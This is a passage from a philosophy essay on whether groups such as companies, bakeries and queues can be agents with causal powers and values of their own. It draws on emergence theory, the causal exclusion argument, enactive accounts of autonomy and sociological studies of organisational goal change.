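The human chain raises the worry that closure is too easy to achieve. Stoutland (2008) would presumably exclude the chain, because he thinks a collective agent cannot be transitory and needs a history of practice. People can become a "plural agent" just by playing a string quartet or nailing up a board together. They can found a company in a day only because groups of that kind already existed that nobody had founded by declaration. Lewis-Martin is right that there is no obvious minimum lifespan for an agent, but Stoutland's point about practice does not depend on one.

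Counting the chain as an agent also affects who is to blame if the rescue goes wrong, because Lewis-Martin wants the classification to guide judgements of responsibility. He thinks that when a mere collection of people does wrong, we can always hold at least one person fully responsible, but that when a group agent does wrong, there may be nobody who is fully responsible. If a rescuer let go out of spite and the swimmer drowned, it would be strange to partly excuse him because the chain had been operationally closed.

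Stricter kinds of closure might exclude such cases. In *The problem of functional boundaries in prebiotic and inter-biological systems*, Bich describes one that requires a system to produce mutually dependent constraints that control how it builds its parts and exchanges matter and energy with its surroundings. He acknowledges that limit cases are still a challenge. *Minimal Organizational Requirements for the Ascription of Animal Personality to Social Groups*, which discusses insect colonies, calls for a feedback system that regulates the subsystems.

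A company can have something like this. Its budget and its rules about who may accept a job govern both John's quotes and Jane's painting, and it can assign Jane to a house, while it can only make its customers an offer. A chain formed in a minute has no such system. Using regulation as the test therefore seems to exclude the chain and put employees and customers on different sides of the boundary. But the difference between an instruction and an offer depends on contracts and shared rules. Lewis-Martin says his notion of a group agent does not depend on any particular legal or social conditions, so he could not adopt this solution without changing his account.

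He defends only an account of individuality. He would even let a crystal count as a self-individuating system, because asymmetry and normativity will prevent it from counting as an agent. The same must apply to groups, so showing that a chain, a company or a university is closed cannot show that it is an agent. The chain seems unlikely to meet the normativity condition. Its aim is to save the swimmer, and once it has done so it has no reason to exist, whereas a bacterium that finds sugar is better able to continue.

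The painting company has a better chance. Suppose its bookings fall every winter, when it is too wet to paint outdoors. John notices the drop, advertises indoor work at a discount, and ends the discount when bookings recover. The response begins when a harmful trend appears, reverses it and then stops, and it protects the income the rest of the company depends on. But it was John who noticed the trend and placed the advertisement. Tomczyk accepts that a group's living members are directly responsible for meeting the conditions of asymmetry and normativity, but she still counts some groups as agents. To defend this, she has to explain what the company contributes to the response beyond what John and Jane do.

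## Can a group cause anything that its members do not?

When bookings fell in winter, John noticed and placed the advertisement that brought customers back. If John's actions fully explain the recovery, the painting company contributed nothing to it and was not the source of any action. A group agent therefore needs some causal power of its own. Philosophers who think groups have such powers usually appeal to emergence, in which a whole has properties or causal powers that its parts lack when they are not organised into that whole.

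### Weak and strong emergence

In 1843 John Stuart Mill pointed out that the effects of some causes add up, as when two forces push the same object, while other causes combine to produce an effect that nobody could predict by adding. George Henry Lewes later called the second kind of effect "emergent". Barandiaran (2025), in *Emergence and Autonomous Agency*, quotes a stricter definition that the philosopher C. D. Broad gave in 1925. For Broad, a property of a whole made up of A, B and C in some relation R is emergent if nobody could deduce it, even in theory, from complete knowledge of A, B and C in isolation or in other arrangements.

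Philosophers now distinguish two strengths of emergence. In weak emergence, we cannot work out what the whole will do by analysing its parts, and must simulate it in detail. Reynolds's flock, for example, follows three short rules, but we have to run them to find out when it will turn. In strong emergence, the whole also has new causal powers that influence its own parts, which is called downward causation. *How causal is “circular causality”?* distinguishes this from the ordinary case in which a large thing affects small things that are not part of it, such as a stone that breaks a window and disrupts the bonds between the molecules in the glass.

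Strong emergence would give groups powers of their own. But it implies that either the members and their interactions don't fully cause what the members do, or some effects have two full sets of causes. Weak emergence has neither implication, but it is mainly about what we can predict. A group might be very hard to predict without doing anything that its members don't do.

### What people can do only when organised

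The sociologist Dave Elder-Vass, in *Collective Intentionality and Causal Powers*, defends a position between these two. He thinks that a whole has a causal power if its parts, related as they are, can do something that they could not do without those relations, even collectively. His example is a hi-fi. One component turns reflected laser light into an electrical signal, another amplifies it, and a magnet moves the speaker cone. The same components lying in a box cannot play music. Even though we can explain every step in the process, only the assembled system has the power to play music.

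Organisations work similarly. Elder-Vass gives the example of a sales assistant who can sell goods that belong to her company. Her customers rightly believe that they are paying the company when they hand her their money. A passer-by who stepped behind the counter and made the same movements would be stealing. The difference is the assistant's role, which Elder-Vass analyses as a bundle of norms about how someone in her position should act.

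Understanding Society's *Structures and structuration* (2011), a blog post on Elder-Vass's theory, questions whether a power that we can explain in this way is emergent. Its example is sugar, which is sweet although carbon, hydrogen and oxygen are not. Chemistry and the workings of our taste receptors explain the sweetness, so the post concludes that it is not a novel causal power. This is correct on Broad's definition of emergence. Elder-Vass uses a weaker one, but the choice between them matters little for group agency. The important question is which thing has the power, and we can explain how a hi-fi plays music without concluding that the amplifier plays it by itself.

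### The norm circle and the queue

Elder-Vass's main example is the norm circle, the group of people who jointly endorse and enforce a norm. Suppose the bakery has a norm that whoever empties the flour bin refills it. Maria leaves the bin empty and Tom tells her off. When she refills it the following week, Ines thanks her. After several episodes like this, Maria expects most of her colleagues to react the same way, and she starts refilling the bin even when Tom and Ines are away. When a new baker later leaves it empty, Maria tells him off, confident that the others would support her.

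An individual performs each of these acts. But if Tom were the only person who cared about the bin, Maria could blame his complaint on bad temper. His complaint works because others have reacted the same way and she expects them to do so again. Tom, in turn, is more willing to complain because he expects the others to back him. According to Elder-Vass, this dependence on others makes Tom's complaint an exercise of the circle's power as well as his own act. The circle's own effect is a general tendency to comply.

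The members don't need to know that they form a circle. Elder-Vass says that someone enforcing a norm might believe that God, the law or the nation backs it. She only has to expect, correctly, that others would support her. He calls this a minimal kind of collective intention. Membership differs from norm to norm, so Tom may belong to the circle that protects the flour bin but not to the one that disapproves of swearing.

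One could object that Maria's belief alone explains why she refills the bin, since she would refill it even if she were wrong about her colleagues. That is true on any given day, but Elder-Vass answers that without a circle, experience would soon contradict such beliefs. The circle therefore explains why the belief lasts and why so many people share it, more than it explains any single refilling. This account also fits scientists' usual assumption that causes come before their effects, since last month's reactions influence what Maria does today.

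In a queue, people who want the same thing accept, without having to say so, that they must get it one at a time. A newcomer joins at the back, those already waiting keep their order, and the clerk serves whoever is at the front. Elder-Vass says the queue has the power to order people's access while avoiding most of the conflict that might otherwise arise. One person standing politely behind a crowd that is pushing towards the counter does not form a queue. The effect belongs to the whole because no individual can produce it.

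Elder-Vass holds that only some interactions between people create new powers. Two strangers who pass in the street without greeting each other have none as a pair. Two friends on a walk have at most a limited one, because walking together seems only to make each feel obliged to keep to the arrangement.

### The exclusion argument

An argument by the philosopher Jaegwon Kim threatens all such powers. Kim argued against the view that mental states are distinct from the brain states that underlie them but still cause behaviour. List notes in *Causation and causal explanation* that the same argument applies to social systems, with individuals in place of the brain and the group in place of the mind. Suppose the bakery's board votes to dismiss a baker called Peter, and Peter stops coming to work.

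1. The bakery's decision supervenes on what its people did, but is distinct from it, because different votes could have produced the same decision.
2. What the people did on this occasion was sufficient to make Peter stop coming.
3. If something is sufficient for an effect, then nothing distinct that supervenes on it causes that effect.
4. So the bakery's decision did not cause Peter to stop coming.

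The third step is the exclusion principle. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mind and the Causal Exclusion Problem* states it as the claim that an event cannot have more than one sufficient cause. Some versions make an exception for overdetermination, as when two burning matches land in the same haystack. That exception doesn't cover the bakery and its people, because the bakery can't do anything unless somebody in it does something.

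The directors' votes make up the decision to dismiss Peter, and he is not a director. His dismissal may look like downward causation because he is part of the bakery, but some parts of the bakery are acting on another part, as when a hand scratches a leg. The exclusion argument would be just as strong if the board had cancelled an order from an outside supplier.

Elder-Vass's account suggests the reply that the directors can dismiss Peter only because they are organised as a board. If the same seven people met in a pub and voted that Peter should go, he would still have his job. Their power to dismiss him therefore depends on the organisation, even if we can fully explain how that power works.

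This refutes anyone who tries to explain the dismissal using only facts about the seven people considered separately. It doesn't refute Kim, who can include the relations between people in the lower-level cause. Step 2 then refers to seven people voting as a board, under rules that Peter and the payroll clerk accept, and that still seems sufficient to cause the dismissal. Elder-Vass could answer that seven people so related, together with the rest of the staff, simply *are* the bakery. But that would mean rejecting step 1, because the bakery's power would no longer be distinct from that of its people in their relations. Rejecting it seems reasonable, since we don't treat a wall and its bricks as competing causes when the wall stops a car.

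*What's in a System?* develops a similar thought into an argument against Elder-Vass, arguing that individuals' actions constitute social facts rather than cause them, so we need no structural powers in addition to what people do. On this view, the directors' votes were the board's decision, not its cause. The paper accepts that its approach must explain things like unequal power and the persistence of institutions in terms of actors alone. Its disagreement with Elder-Vass is smaller than it looks. If the votes constitute the decision, they don't compete with it as a cause, and we can say that the board caused Peter to leave without adding any force beyond those the directors exerted.

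### Which cause makes the difference?

List and Menzies, in *Non-Reductive Physicalism and the Limits of the Exclusion Principle*, reject step 3 instead. They argue that being sufficient for an effect is not the same as causing it. A cause has to make a difference, which they define by two conditions. F makes a difference to G if and only if:

- in every relevantly similar situation where F is present, G is present;
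- in every relevantly similar situation where F is absent, G is absent.

They borrow an example from the philosopher Stephen Yablo. A pigeon has learned to peck at red things and nothing else, and it pecks at a crimson target. The crimson colour was sufficient for the peck, but it does not meet the second condition because the pigeon would also have pecked at a scarlet target. The target's redness meets both conditions.

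They also discuss research by Richard Andersen's group at Caltech, which recorded neurons in a part of monkeys' brains that encodes plans to reach. A program used the neurons' average firing rates to predict, with 67.5 per cent accuracy, which of eight targets a monkey would reach for. Very different sequences of individual firings can produce the same average rate. List and Menzies conclude that the monkey's intention, not the exact firings, made the difference to its reaching, because it would have had the same intention and reached for the same target if the firings had been slightly different.

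Suppose dismissing Peter took four of the board's seven votes, and five directors voted for it. One of the five, Nadia, nearly voted against. If she had, the exact pattern of votes would have been different but Peter would still have lost his job, so the exact votes fail the second condition. The board's decision meets both conditions, because Peter leaves if the board decides to dismiss him and stays if it doesn't. The decision, rather than the exact votes, therefore made the difference. List and Menzies call this downwards exclusion, because the higher-level cause excludes the lower-level one.

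It depends on the case. If the rules had required all seven directors to agree, any change in the votes would have saved Peter, so the votes and the decision would both have made a difference. Or suppose the bakery has to lose one baker, and the director on duty chooses which. Karl is on duty and picks Peter, whom he dislikes, while any other director would have picked someone else. Peter left because Karl made the choice, and the fact that the bakery chose somebody does not explain it. List and Menzies accept all three possibilities. They prove that the exclusion principle holds for some systems and fails for others, so nobody can settle the matter just by thinking about the concept of a cause.

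Kim replies that a cause must produce or generate its effect, and that making a difference is a weaker relation. On his view, somebody typed the letter to Peter and somebody stopped his wages, and the bakery itself produced nothing further. List and Menzies answer that Kim does not explain what "production" means. If it just means that the effect reliably follows, then a man who takes a contraceptive pill produces his own failure to get pregnant. This is a fair complaint about the definition, but I doubt it would persuade anyone who already finds the idea of production clear enough.

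The weaker relation may be enough for group agency anyway, because the asymmetry condition concerns what depends on the system's state, not what that state physically produces.

Individualists can raise a more awkward objection by describing the votes less exactly. "At least four directors voted to dismiss Peter" is a statement about individuals, and it passes both conditions. Defenders of group causation can reply that it already mentions directors and a threshold, which only the bakery's rules explain. The description would also fail if the board had delegated the decision to a manager, because the bakery could then have dismissed Peter without any directors voting. To cover every such route, the individualist would need a long list whose items have little in common except that each counts as the bakery's decision. List and Spiekermann (2013) draw roughly the same line in *Methodological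 Individualism and Holism in Political Science*, where they hold that we need group-level explanations when a social regularity is robust to changes in how individuals realise it.

The same test applies to John's advertisement. If the company has a rule that whoever handles bookings must offer a discount when bookings drop by a fifth, then anyone in John's job would have placed the advertisement, so the rule made the difference rather than the fact that it was John. If there was no rule and nobody else would have thought of it, John made the difference. Rules probably make the difference more often in a large firm with written procedures, and individuals more often in a two-person company.

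### From selection to agency

Barandiaran, one of the three philosophers who proposed the 2009 definition of agency, uses the idea of selection to connect emergence to agency. When you sift flour, the size of the sieve's holes explains which particles end up in the bowl, and tracing each particle's path would add almost nothing. But a sieve is separate from the flour, and he wants a case in which a system selects among the movements of its own parts.

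Barandiaran's example of emergence is Bénard cells, which form when a thin layer of liquid is heated from below. At first the heat simply spreads upwards. Above a certain point, small fluctuations grow and the liquid organises itself into rolling currents that carry heat away faster. The overall pattern then governs how the molecules move, and their movement keeps the pattern going. Barandiaran still regards this as genuine emergence, because no individual molecule, average or smaller set of parts explains what happens. But he grants that the pattern is nothing over and above all the molecules in all their relations. That concession brings him close to Elder-Vass, and it allows Kim to reply that the molecules in their relations produce all the effects.

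Bénard cells and tornadoes are not agents. A tornado can destroy a town, but it cannot counter a threat to its existence, and neither can a candle flame. Barandiaran therefore distinguishes structural emergence, in which interacting parts form a law-like pattern, from organisational emergence, in which different parts do different jobs that together maintain the whole. He puts flocks, crowds and traffic jams in the first group, and organisms, ecosystems and human organisations in the second, though he says the boundary is not sharp.

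His model of the second kind is a protocell, a simple precursor of the living cell, with three reactions:

- A → B + W
- B → C + M
- C + F → 2A

F is food, W is waste, and M is the material of the membrane. The cycle makes more of A, which starts it again. B has to yield M fast enough to replace the membrane as it decays. The membrane has to admit food slowly enough that the cell doesn't burst and quickly enough that the cycle doesn't stop. The protocell controls some of the conditions it depends on by regulating what passes through its membrane, and Barandiaran counts this as a minimal form of agency.

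A firm resembles the protocell in some ways. Its hiring rules select who gets in, much as a membrane controls what enters a cell, and the people who get in carry out and revise the rules. But Barandiaran's detailed argument is about chemistry and bacteria. He names human organisations as examples of organisational emergence, and governments as systems that really have agency, without working through a case of either. His argument gives a good reason to look for self-maintaining control in a firm, but researchers still have to study firms to find out whether it is there.

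### Power without a purpose

On Elder-Vass's account, markets have causal powers because they produce growth, inflation and cycles of boom and bust, yet few people would call them agents. A queue also changes where people stand and when they get served, but it doesn't seem to pursue anything. A group must have causal power to be an agent, because otherwise it could not be a source of activity, but markets and queues suggest that causal power is not enough.

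One could try to exclude cases like the tornado by requiring choice. Tomczyk reports Howard Pattee's view that a system acts only when it can select between alternatives, and that otherwise its states merely follow one another according to law. She observes that this presupposes a kind of causality that originates in the system and goes beyond what laws govern. That seems to be strong emergence, with all its problems. Barandiaran's requirement that the system control some of the conditions of its own existence excludes the tornado with fewer assumptions.

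It is less obvious that the requirement excludes the queue. If someone pushes in, the people behind protest until the offender goes to the back. A threat to the order has set off a response that removes it, which looks rather like adaptivity. But the people protesting are defending their own places, and they want the queue to end as soon as possible. If the clerk works so fast that nobody is left waiting, nobody tries to bring the queue back. By contrast, when a bakery runs out of customers, its staff cut prices and put a sign in the street, though they may be doing this for the bakery's sake or only for their wages.

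## Does an organisation create its values or borrow them from people?

Bakers who cut prices to save their bakery may care only about their wages. If so, the bakery's apparent effort to survive is really the bakers' effort. Tomczyk thinks some groups do more than borrow their members' aims. On her view, a group's norms form as the group produces itself, so they are both an effect and a cause of the group.

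### Tomczyk's argument

Her reasoning goes roughly as follows:

1. The norms that guide a group's members make up its organisational structure.
2. This structure produces the group's decisions and aspirations, and keeps the group going.
3. The norms themselves are among the things that the structure produces.
4. Whatever a group's own structure produces comes from within the group.
5. So the group's norms, and the values it pursues by following them, come from within it.

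Norms plausibly make up a group's structure. A bakery differs from some people in a room largely because it has rules about who orders the flour, who may sign for a loan and what happens when someone is ill. But a rule can be part of that structure whether or not the group created it. If food law requires bakers to keep raw eggs away from finished cakes, that rule shapes how the kitchen runs as much as any rule the bakers made themselves.

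It is less clear that the structure always keeps the group going. Perhaps the bakery's staff take home unsold cakes, and have started baking too many. That norm is slowly ruining the business. If a norm is the group's own only when it helps the group survive, this one is not the bakery's own, even though it is as much a part of how the bakery works as any other.

The main difficulty is that "produces" in step 3 could mean either that the structure creates norms or that it maintains them. Experienced bakers teach recruits to refill the flour bin, and their colleagues' reactions reinforce the habit, as in Elder-Vass's norm circles. Last year's norm shaped the behaviour that passed it on to this year's recruits, so a norm can be both cause and effect without paradox, but this doesn't explain how the norm began.

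Now suppose the bakery is a franchise that follows a manual from head office. The manual's rules make up the bakery's structure and keep it profitable, and the staff teach them to every newcomer. The bakery therefore produces its norms in the sense that it maintains them. But head office wrote the rules and can change them at any time, so it would be odd to say that they come from within the bakery.

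Tomczyk could exclude the franchise, because she says elsewhere in her paper that no external entity may impose rules on an autonomous system or control whether it follows them. The condition is sensible, but the argument from structure doesn't show that any particular group meets it. To find out, we would have to look at who sets and enforces the group's rules.

The queue, an example Tomczyk takes from Elder-Vass, raises a similar problem. She says the queue itself produces the norm its members follow. But most people have already learned how to queue from their parents and from other queues, so a line at the post office may reinforce the norm without having created it.

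The same norm can also serve different values. If the bakery gives yesterday's bread to a shelter, the practice might express generosity, a concern for freshness or an interest in tax relief. Even if the bakery produced the norm, we would need to know more about how it makes decisions to say which value the norm serves.

### Founders and living members

Tomczyk accepts that people who deliberately form a group do so to further some value. But where a value came from doesn't settle whose it is now, so this origin doesn't show that the group's values are borrowed, as a thermostat's purpose is. A woman may be honest because her parents taught her to be. The value is still hers if she stays honest when they aren't watching, works out what honesty requires in situations they never faced, and could change her mind about it.

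Something similar could happen in a bakery. Its founder wanted to sell good, cheap bread in a poor district. Thirty years after her death the district has become rich, and the managers open a second shop in a poor area across town because they think the bakery exists to sell cheap bread to poor people. No outsider requires this, and the founder left no instructions about it. A trust, by contrast, might have a deed that requires it to sell cheap bread in the original district. Its trustees would prefer to move, but a court would stop them. Both values came from a founder, but only the trust depends on an outside authority to maintain its value.

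The comparison with the honest woman is imperfect because she could care about things before her parents taught her anything, whereas the bakery cannot care about anything without its people. Tomczyk herself relies on a group's living members to meet the normativity condition.

Tomczyk's discussion of people who use tools helps explain why she still counts the group as an agent. Suppose someone solves a problem with a computer program, and the person and the program continually affect each other. Following an idea of Andy Clark and David Chalmers, Tomczyk treats the two as a single extended cognitive system. She argues that this system is an autonomous agent, although only the human part has motives, intentions or responsibility. The processes that carry out the task run through both parts, and in her view it doesn't matter where in the system initiative and control lie.

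This makes it too easy for a system to have values of its own. The person and the program pursue the person's goal, and joining them did not produce or change that goal. The goal is inside the larger system only because the person is. If groups have values only in this way, calling a group meaning-productive means only that its members have values.

But a group's values need not be borrowed just because they depend on living members. A person's honesty also depends on living cells, and no cell is honest. A bakery might depend on its people in two ways. It may need them to carry out its values, since someone has to notice a bad loaf and throw it away. Or the content of its values may depend on them, so that it cares about cheap bread only as long as they do. The second kind of dependence would make the value theirs. Tomczyk's concession about living members is compatible with either kind.

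### Commitments that members need not share

The philosopher Kendy Hess argues that corporations have commitments whose content does not depend on their members' in this way. *Corporate Crocodile Tears?* (Björnsson and Hess 2017) describes an imaginary company, Acme, a small manufacturer of industrial chemicals that aims to be profitable and environmentally responsible. Its board is considering whether to produce additives for steel. The directors are supposed to reason from Acme's commitments, not their own, so they don't need a personal opinion about steel. They might even vote to abandon the environmental commitment because it conflicts with Acme's other aims, although each of them cares about the environment.

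All the directors might vote the same way and still adopt a policy that none of them would choose for themselves. The discursive dilemma, by contrast, arises only when different majorities disagree.

Björnsson and Hess acknowledge that the members also act on their own preferences, since they presumably prefer working for Acme to being unemployed. But wanting a job at Acme is not the same as wanting Acme to have its aims. This is a good reply to the worry about the bakers' wages, because wages may explain why the bakers do what the bakery requires, but not why the bakery requires that in particular.

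A commitment can also arise without anyone deciding on it. Junior staff at Acme discard some options as they prepare proposals for the board, so a board of environmentalists could approve a polluting product without knowing that a cleaner version had been possible. *The free will of corporations (and other collectives)* (Hess, 2014) describes a change in the other direction. As the costs of pollution accumulate, various employees respond to those they see, and over time Acme may develop a habit of good environmental practice that nobody planned.

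Critics say that corporations are puppets of whoever controls them. Hess answers that they act from commitments of their own. She thinks that forcing a belief on a corporation against its existing commitments would be like brainwashing or hypnosis, and that the belief would not really be the corporation's. She considers such cases extremely unusual, because new chief executives usually make changes gradually and have to work with the commitments already in place. This is an empirical claim, and it seems less likely to hold for a firm whose founder still owns all the shares. *Do group agents have free will?* points out that her defence also barely addresses whether a corporation could have done otherwise. But that paper is about responsibility, and a value can be one's own even if one could not have had a different one.

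Björnsson and Hess also compare an organisation's members to the events in a person's brain. Those events influence what she does, but this doesn't undermine her control as long as her own commitments and reasoning largely shape them. The comparison is weakened by the fact that directors, unlike neurons, can privately agree to give the company a new purpose. Whether Acme's commitments control its directors' reasoning or only give them a justification to cite afterwards will depend on the board.

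Acme also has its aims from the start of the story. Reasoning from them may produce new plans, but the aims themselves could be the founders'. And when "be profitable" conflicts with "be environmentally responsible", the directors can't tell from the aims alone which should give way. If they answer from their own sense of what matters, Acme has borrowed the answer from them.

Still, an organisation could acquire a new priority through a series of such answers. Suppose the bakery's first manager buys cheaper flour during a bad year to avoid raising prices. Her successor looks up what she did and cuts the number of loaves baked by hand. The next manager finds two precedents and concludes that at this bakery low prices come before quality. None of them had that general view, and the founder would have rejected it, but it now guides what the bakery buys and whom it hires. People supplied the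 concerns for price and quality, but the ranking came from the way the bakery uses its past decisions. This seems to be the clearest case of an organisation creating a value.

### Norms that existed before the group

Pierre Steiner and John Stewart stress that individuals encounter social norms as heteronomous, or imposed from outside, so they would object to the view that a group's members simply make up its norms as they interact. Someone who joins a conversation didn't invent its language or the expectation that speakers take turns. Steiner and Stewart add that such constraints create possibilities. Nobody could make a promise or get married without accepting rules that someone else made.

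This challenges Tomczyk, who relies partly on another enactive theory, by Hanne De Jaegher and Ezequiel Di Paolo, in which interaction itself can become autonomous. For example, two people in a corridor may step aside in the same direction, then both step back, and so on. Each correction blocks the other person again, so for a moment the interaction keeps itself going against both their wishes. Steiner and Stewart think that interaction may create a pattern like this but not a truly social order, such as contract law, because that order exists before the people who meet within it.

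A new baker did not create the rule about the flour bin, but perhaps the bakery did. Stapleton and Froese allow for this when they describe institutions as independent of the people who pass through them. They also say that an agent can let social norms take precedence for a while and then return to its own norms. So a baker might follow the bakery's norms while at work without adopting them as values.

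However, much of what the new baker has to accept, such as accounting rules, employment contracts and the idea of a working week, comes from the society around the bakery. So if an organisation has values of its own, they are probably a small part of the norms that govern it. Cowley and Gahrn-Andersen reject the suggestion that individuals simply "receive" shared norms. They emphasise how people learn, from infancy, to connect institutions and languages with what they are doing at the time. This fits the example of the managers who had to work out what the founder's wish for cheap bread meant in a rich district, but it also gives individuals a larger role in determining what the value is.

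### What organisations do when their purpose changes

Sociologists have described organisations whose aims came to differ from what their founders wanted. In a 1940 essay, *Bureaucratic Structure and Personality*, the American sociologist Robert Merton called one such change the displacement of goals. Officials at first follow a rule because it serves some purpose, but later treat compliance as the purpose. Merton's argument is theoretical, and he supports it with examples rather than a survey of offices. One example is Bernt Balchen, the Norwegian-born pilot who flew the explorer Richard Byrd over the South Pole. American officials held that Balchen could not yet become a citizen because going to Antarctica with Byrd's American expedition had interrupted his required five years of residence.

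Such officials may just be protecting their jobs. Merton's explanation largely supports this, since it includes pensions, promotion by seniority and the training that makes officials cautious. Displacement therefore shows that an aim can develop that no founder intended, but on Merton's account the aim may belong to the officials and not to the organisation.

Philip Selznick's *TVA and the Grass Roots* (1949) is a detailed study of the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal agency that built dams and promoted development in a poor region of the American South. Selznick interviewed its staff and read its internal files. He found that the Authority had handed much of its agricultural programme to the region's agricultural colleges, which helped win local support. The Authority then began to defend the colleges' interests, even against another federal agency that was trying to help poorer farmers.

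The need to protect jobs explains part of this, because without local allies the agency might have lost its funding and its staff might have lost their jobs. But some of the Authority's agricultural staff already shared the colleges' outlook, so they may have acted on conviction. In either case, the Authority's new values seem to have come from its allies. An organisation can therefore depart from its founders' aims without creating any of its own.

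In *Leadership in Administration* (1957), a general essay on leadership rather than a new field study, Selznick wrote that some organisations become "infused with value". People start to prize them for themselves and no longer treat them as tools to be replaced when a better one comes along. This offers another explanation, besides job protection, for why employees might resist a firm's closure, since those who loved the firm might do so even if they all had better jobs to go to. But Selznick is describing people who value an organisation, and they could do so even if it had no values of its own, just as villagers can love a church tower.

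The best-known organisation to outlive its purpose is the National Foundation for Infantile Paralysis, which raised money for American polio patients and for research. It funded Jonas Salk's vaccine, which proved effective in a large trial reported in 1955. For *The Volunteers* (1957), the sociologist David Sills studied the foundation's local chapters and interviewed their members. Many of them valued the foundation for more than its work on polio, and Sills expected it to find a new goal instead of dissolving. In 1958 it turned to birth defects and arthritis, a change sociologists call goal succession. Sills's explanation is more credible because he predicted the change, though this was one forecast about one organisation.

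The foundation's paid staff had salaries to protect, and its national leaders chose the new cause. Most people in the chapters were unpaid, so job protection probably doesn't fully explain their loyalty. But they may have wanted to keep their friends, their standing in the town and an annual campaign they enjoyed, or they may have thought it wasteful to break up a network that was so good at raising money. In any of these cases, the foundation need not have valued anything itself.

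Suppose the foundation nevertheless had its own need to survive. Its appeals brought in donations, which paid for the work behind the next appeals. Any cause that moved donors could have sustained this loop, not only polio or birth defects. The need to survive could therefore explain why the foundation looked for a new cause, but not why it chose birth defects. Similarly, a bank and a bakery both need income, but that need doesn't explain why the bakery cares about bread. If an organisation's values come from self-maintenance, as the enactive account of norms suggests, this mainly explains why it values its own survival, as nearly all organisations do.

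One could reply that fighting polio was part of the foundation's identity. In that case, the old foundation ended in 1958 and a new one took over its offices and volunteers. The organisation could not have survived without its mission, but goal succession would no longer show that an organisation had preserved itself.

Some organisations do close when their work is finished. Freedom to Marry, an American campaign for same-sex marriage, shut down within a year of the Supreme Court's 2015 decision establishing it nationwide, although its staff then had to find other work. Its founder, Evan Wolfson, was still in charge, so the closure may show only that he kept to his original purpose. The Julius Rosenwald Fund, which helped build schools for black children in the American South, closed in 1948. This also followed its founder's wishes, since Rosenwald had required it to spend its money within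 twenty-five years of his death.

We can't infer from these cases how often organisations close or find a new goal, partly because surviving organisations are easier to find and study. The cases do show that organisations don't always put their own survival first. Anyone who argues that groups have values also needs to say in advance what evidence would count against that claim. If carrying on showed that an organisation valued its own survival and closing showed that it valued its mission, every outcome would seem to support the theory.

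### Telling a group's value from its members' interests

Hess suggests in a note that members act on a corporate commitment if they would not have acted as they did without it, even if they neither intend this nor know it. Researchers could apply this test by looking for cases in which the members' interests change while the organisation's rules stay the same, or the other way round.

Suppose the bakery refuses to use frozen dough, even though it would be cheaper. This policy could have several explanations, which lead to different predictions. The bakers may support it because frozen dough would put some of them out of work, or because they are proud of their craft. Or the bakery's training, records and procedures may keep the policy in place.

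| What changes | If the members' interests or attachments sustain the policy | If the bakery's organisation sustains it |
|---|---|---|
| The bakers get a guarantee of equally good jobs elsewhere | It weakens if they were protecting their jobs | It continues |
| People who don't care about craft gradually replace them | It weakens | It continues, and the newcomers apply it to new products |
| The rules and training change, but the staff stay | It continues | It weakens |

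Studying organisations whose staff have guaranteed jobs could also help to explain goal succession. Some government agencies employ civil servants who would move to another department if their agency closed. If those agencies looked for new missions as eagerly as charities whose staff would lose their jobs, the desire to protect jobs would be a less convincing explanation. The civil servants might still be attached to their agency, so one would also want to see what happened to the search for new missions as they left.

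Replacing the staff is harder to use as a test. Björnsson and Hess point out that corporations tend to hire people whose commitments roughly match their own, and members internalise the corporation's commitments over time. A policy might therefore survive a complete change of staff only because the bakery kept hiring people who liked it. Employees who arrive through a merger would provide better evidence, since nobody selected them for their views on the policy.

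The franchised bakery would give the results in the right-hand column, because its manual can outlast any one baker. So researchers would also have to see whether the bakery keeps its rule against frozen dough when head office stops inspecting. If it drops the rule, head office was sustaining the rule. If it keeps the rule and starts amending the rest of the manual to fit, the rule has become the bakery's own, even though someone else wrote it.

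## Can a group have a point of view of its own?

A bakery might keep its rule against frozen dough after everyone who liked the rule has left. One could still doubt that the bakery *values* fresh dough, because a value seems to need someone who holds it. Sugar is significant for the bacterium that swims towards it, but the bakery's rule may be significant only for bakers and customers. If so, the bakery is not meaning-productive in Tomczyk's sense, however well its procedures preserve the rule.

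But "point of view" has several meanings. An accountant can work out what is best from the bakery's point of view by taking its aims and debts as given, and in that sense a company clearly has one. Enactivists use the term in a more basic sense. In *Participatory Sense-Making*, De Jaegher and Di Paolo (2007) hold that an organism has a perspective on the world because it regulates its dealings with the world to keep itself going. On this account, even a bacterium has a perspective. A point of view can also be felt. Philosophers call a being phenomenally conscious if there is something it is like to be it, as there presumably is for a rabbit in pain.

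### When an interaction keeps itself going

De Jaegher and Di Paolo's theory concerns people who meet face to face, such as two people who keep blocking each other in a corridor. Their matching sidesteps prolong the encounter, and the encounter prompts more sidesteps, so De Jaegher and Di Paolo regard the interaction as briefly autonomous in the enactive sense. It ends when somebody does something else, such as saying "after you".

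They define a social interaction as a coupling between at least two autonomous agents who regulate the coupling itself. The coupling must become autonomous without destroying the participants' autonomy. People at a crowded bus stop keep each other warm, but this is not a social interaction because nobody regulates the exchange of heat. If a dancer gave up all control and let her partner carry her around the floor, they would no longer be dancing together.

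People make sense of their surroundings partly by moving and speaking, so an interaction that coordinates what they do can also affect what things mean to them. De Jaegher and Di Paolo call this participatory sense-making. In one of their examples, two people are talking over a video link with a short delay. One remarks that a presentation was pretty good. Hearing no reply, she suspects disagreement and adds that it was good if you like that kind of work. The other, who may have liked it just as much, replies that he supposes someone has to do it. They end up with a lukewarm verdict that perhaps neither held before. Unlike the voting rule in the discursive dilemma, which combines opinions people already have, this interaction changes the opinions.

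This doesn't give the pair a point of view of its own. De Jaegher and Froese (2009), in *On the Role of Social Interaction in Individual Agency*, hold that only agents can make meaning, and that an interaction's autonomy does not seem to give it a perspective. The enactive theory can explain why it doesn't, at least in the corridor example. A perspective requires adaptivity, and when someone says "after you", nothing in the interaction detects this threat to its continuation and counters it.

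Quarrels are a harder case. De Jaegher and Froese cite research by Isabela Granic on parents and teenagers whose aggressive exchanges had become very hard to break. Suppose that whenever a father tries to be kind, his daughter suspects a trick and snaps at him, and he loses his temper. Her reaction does counter a threat to the quarrel, but she is trying to protect herself, much as people in a queue defend their own places. The interaction can therefore frustrate what both of them want without having any wants of its own.

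### Robots with one neuron each

In 2013 Tom Froese, Carlos Gershenson and David Rosenblueth simulated an interaction between very simple robots. As Stapleton and Froese describe the simulation, each robot had a single artificial neuron whose activity varied continuously. Such a neuron cannot oscillate by itself. If its activity is x, and the rate at which x changes depends only on x, then

dx/dt = f(x).

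At any particular value, x must therefore always rise, always fall or always stay put. To oscillate, it would have to pass through the same value once on the way up and once on the way down, which the equation rules out. A continuous system needs at least two variables to oscillate and at least three for chaos, in which tiny differences in the starting state grow until the behaviour becomes unpredictable.

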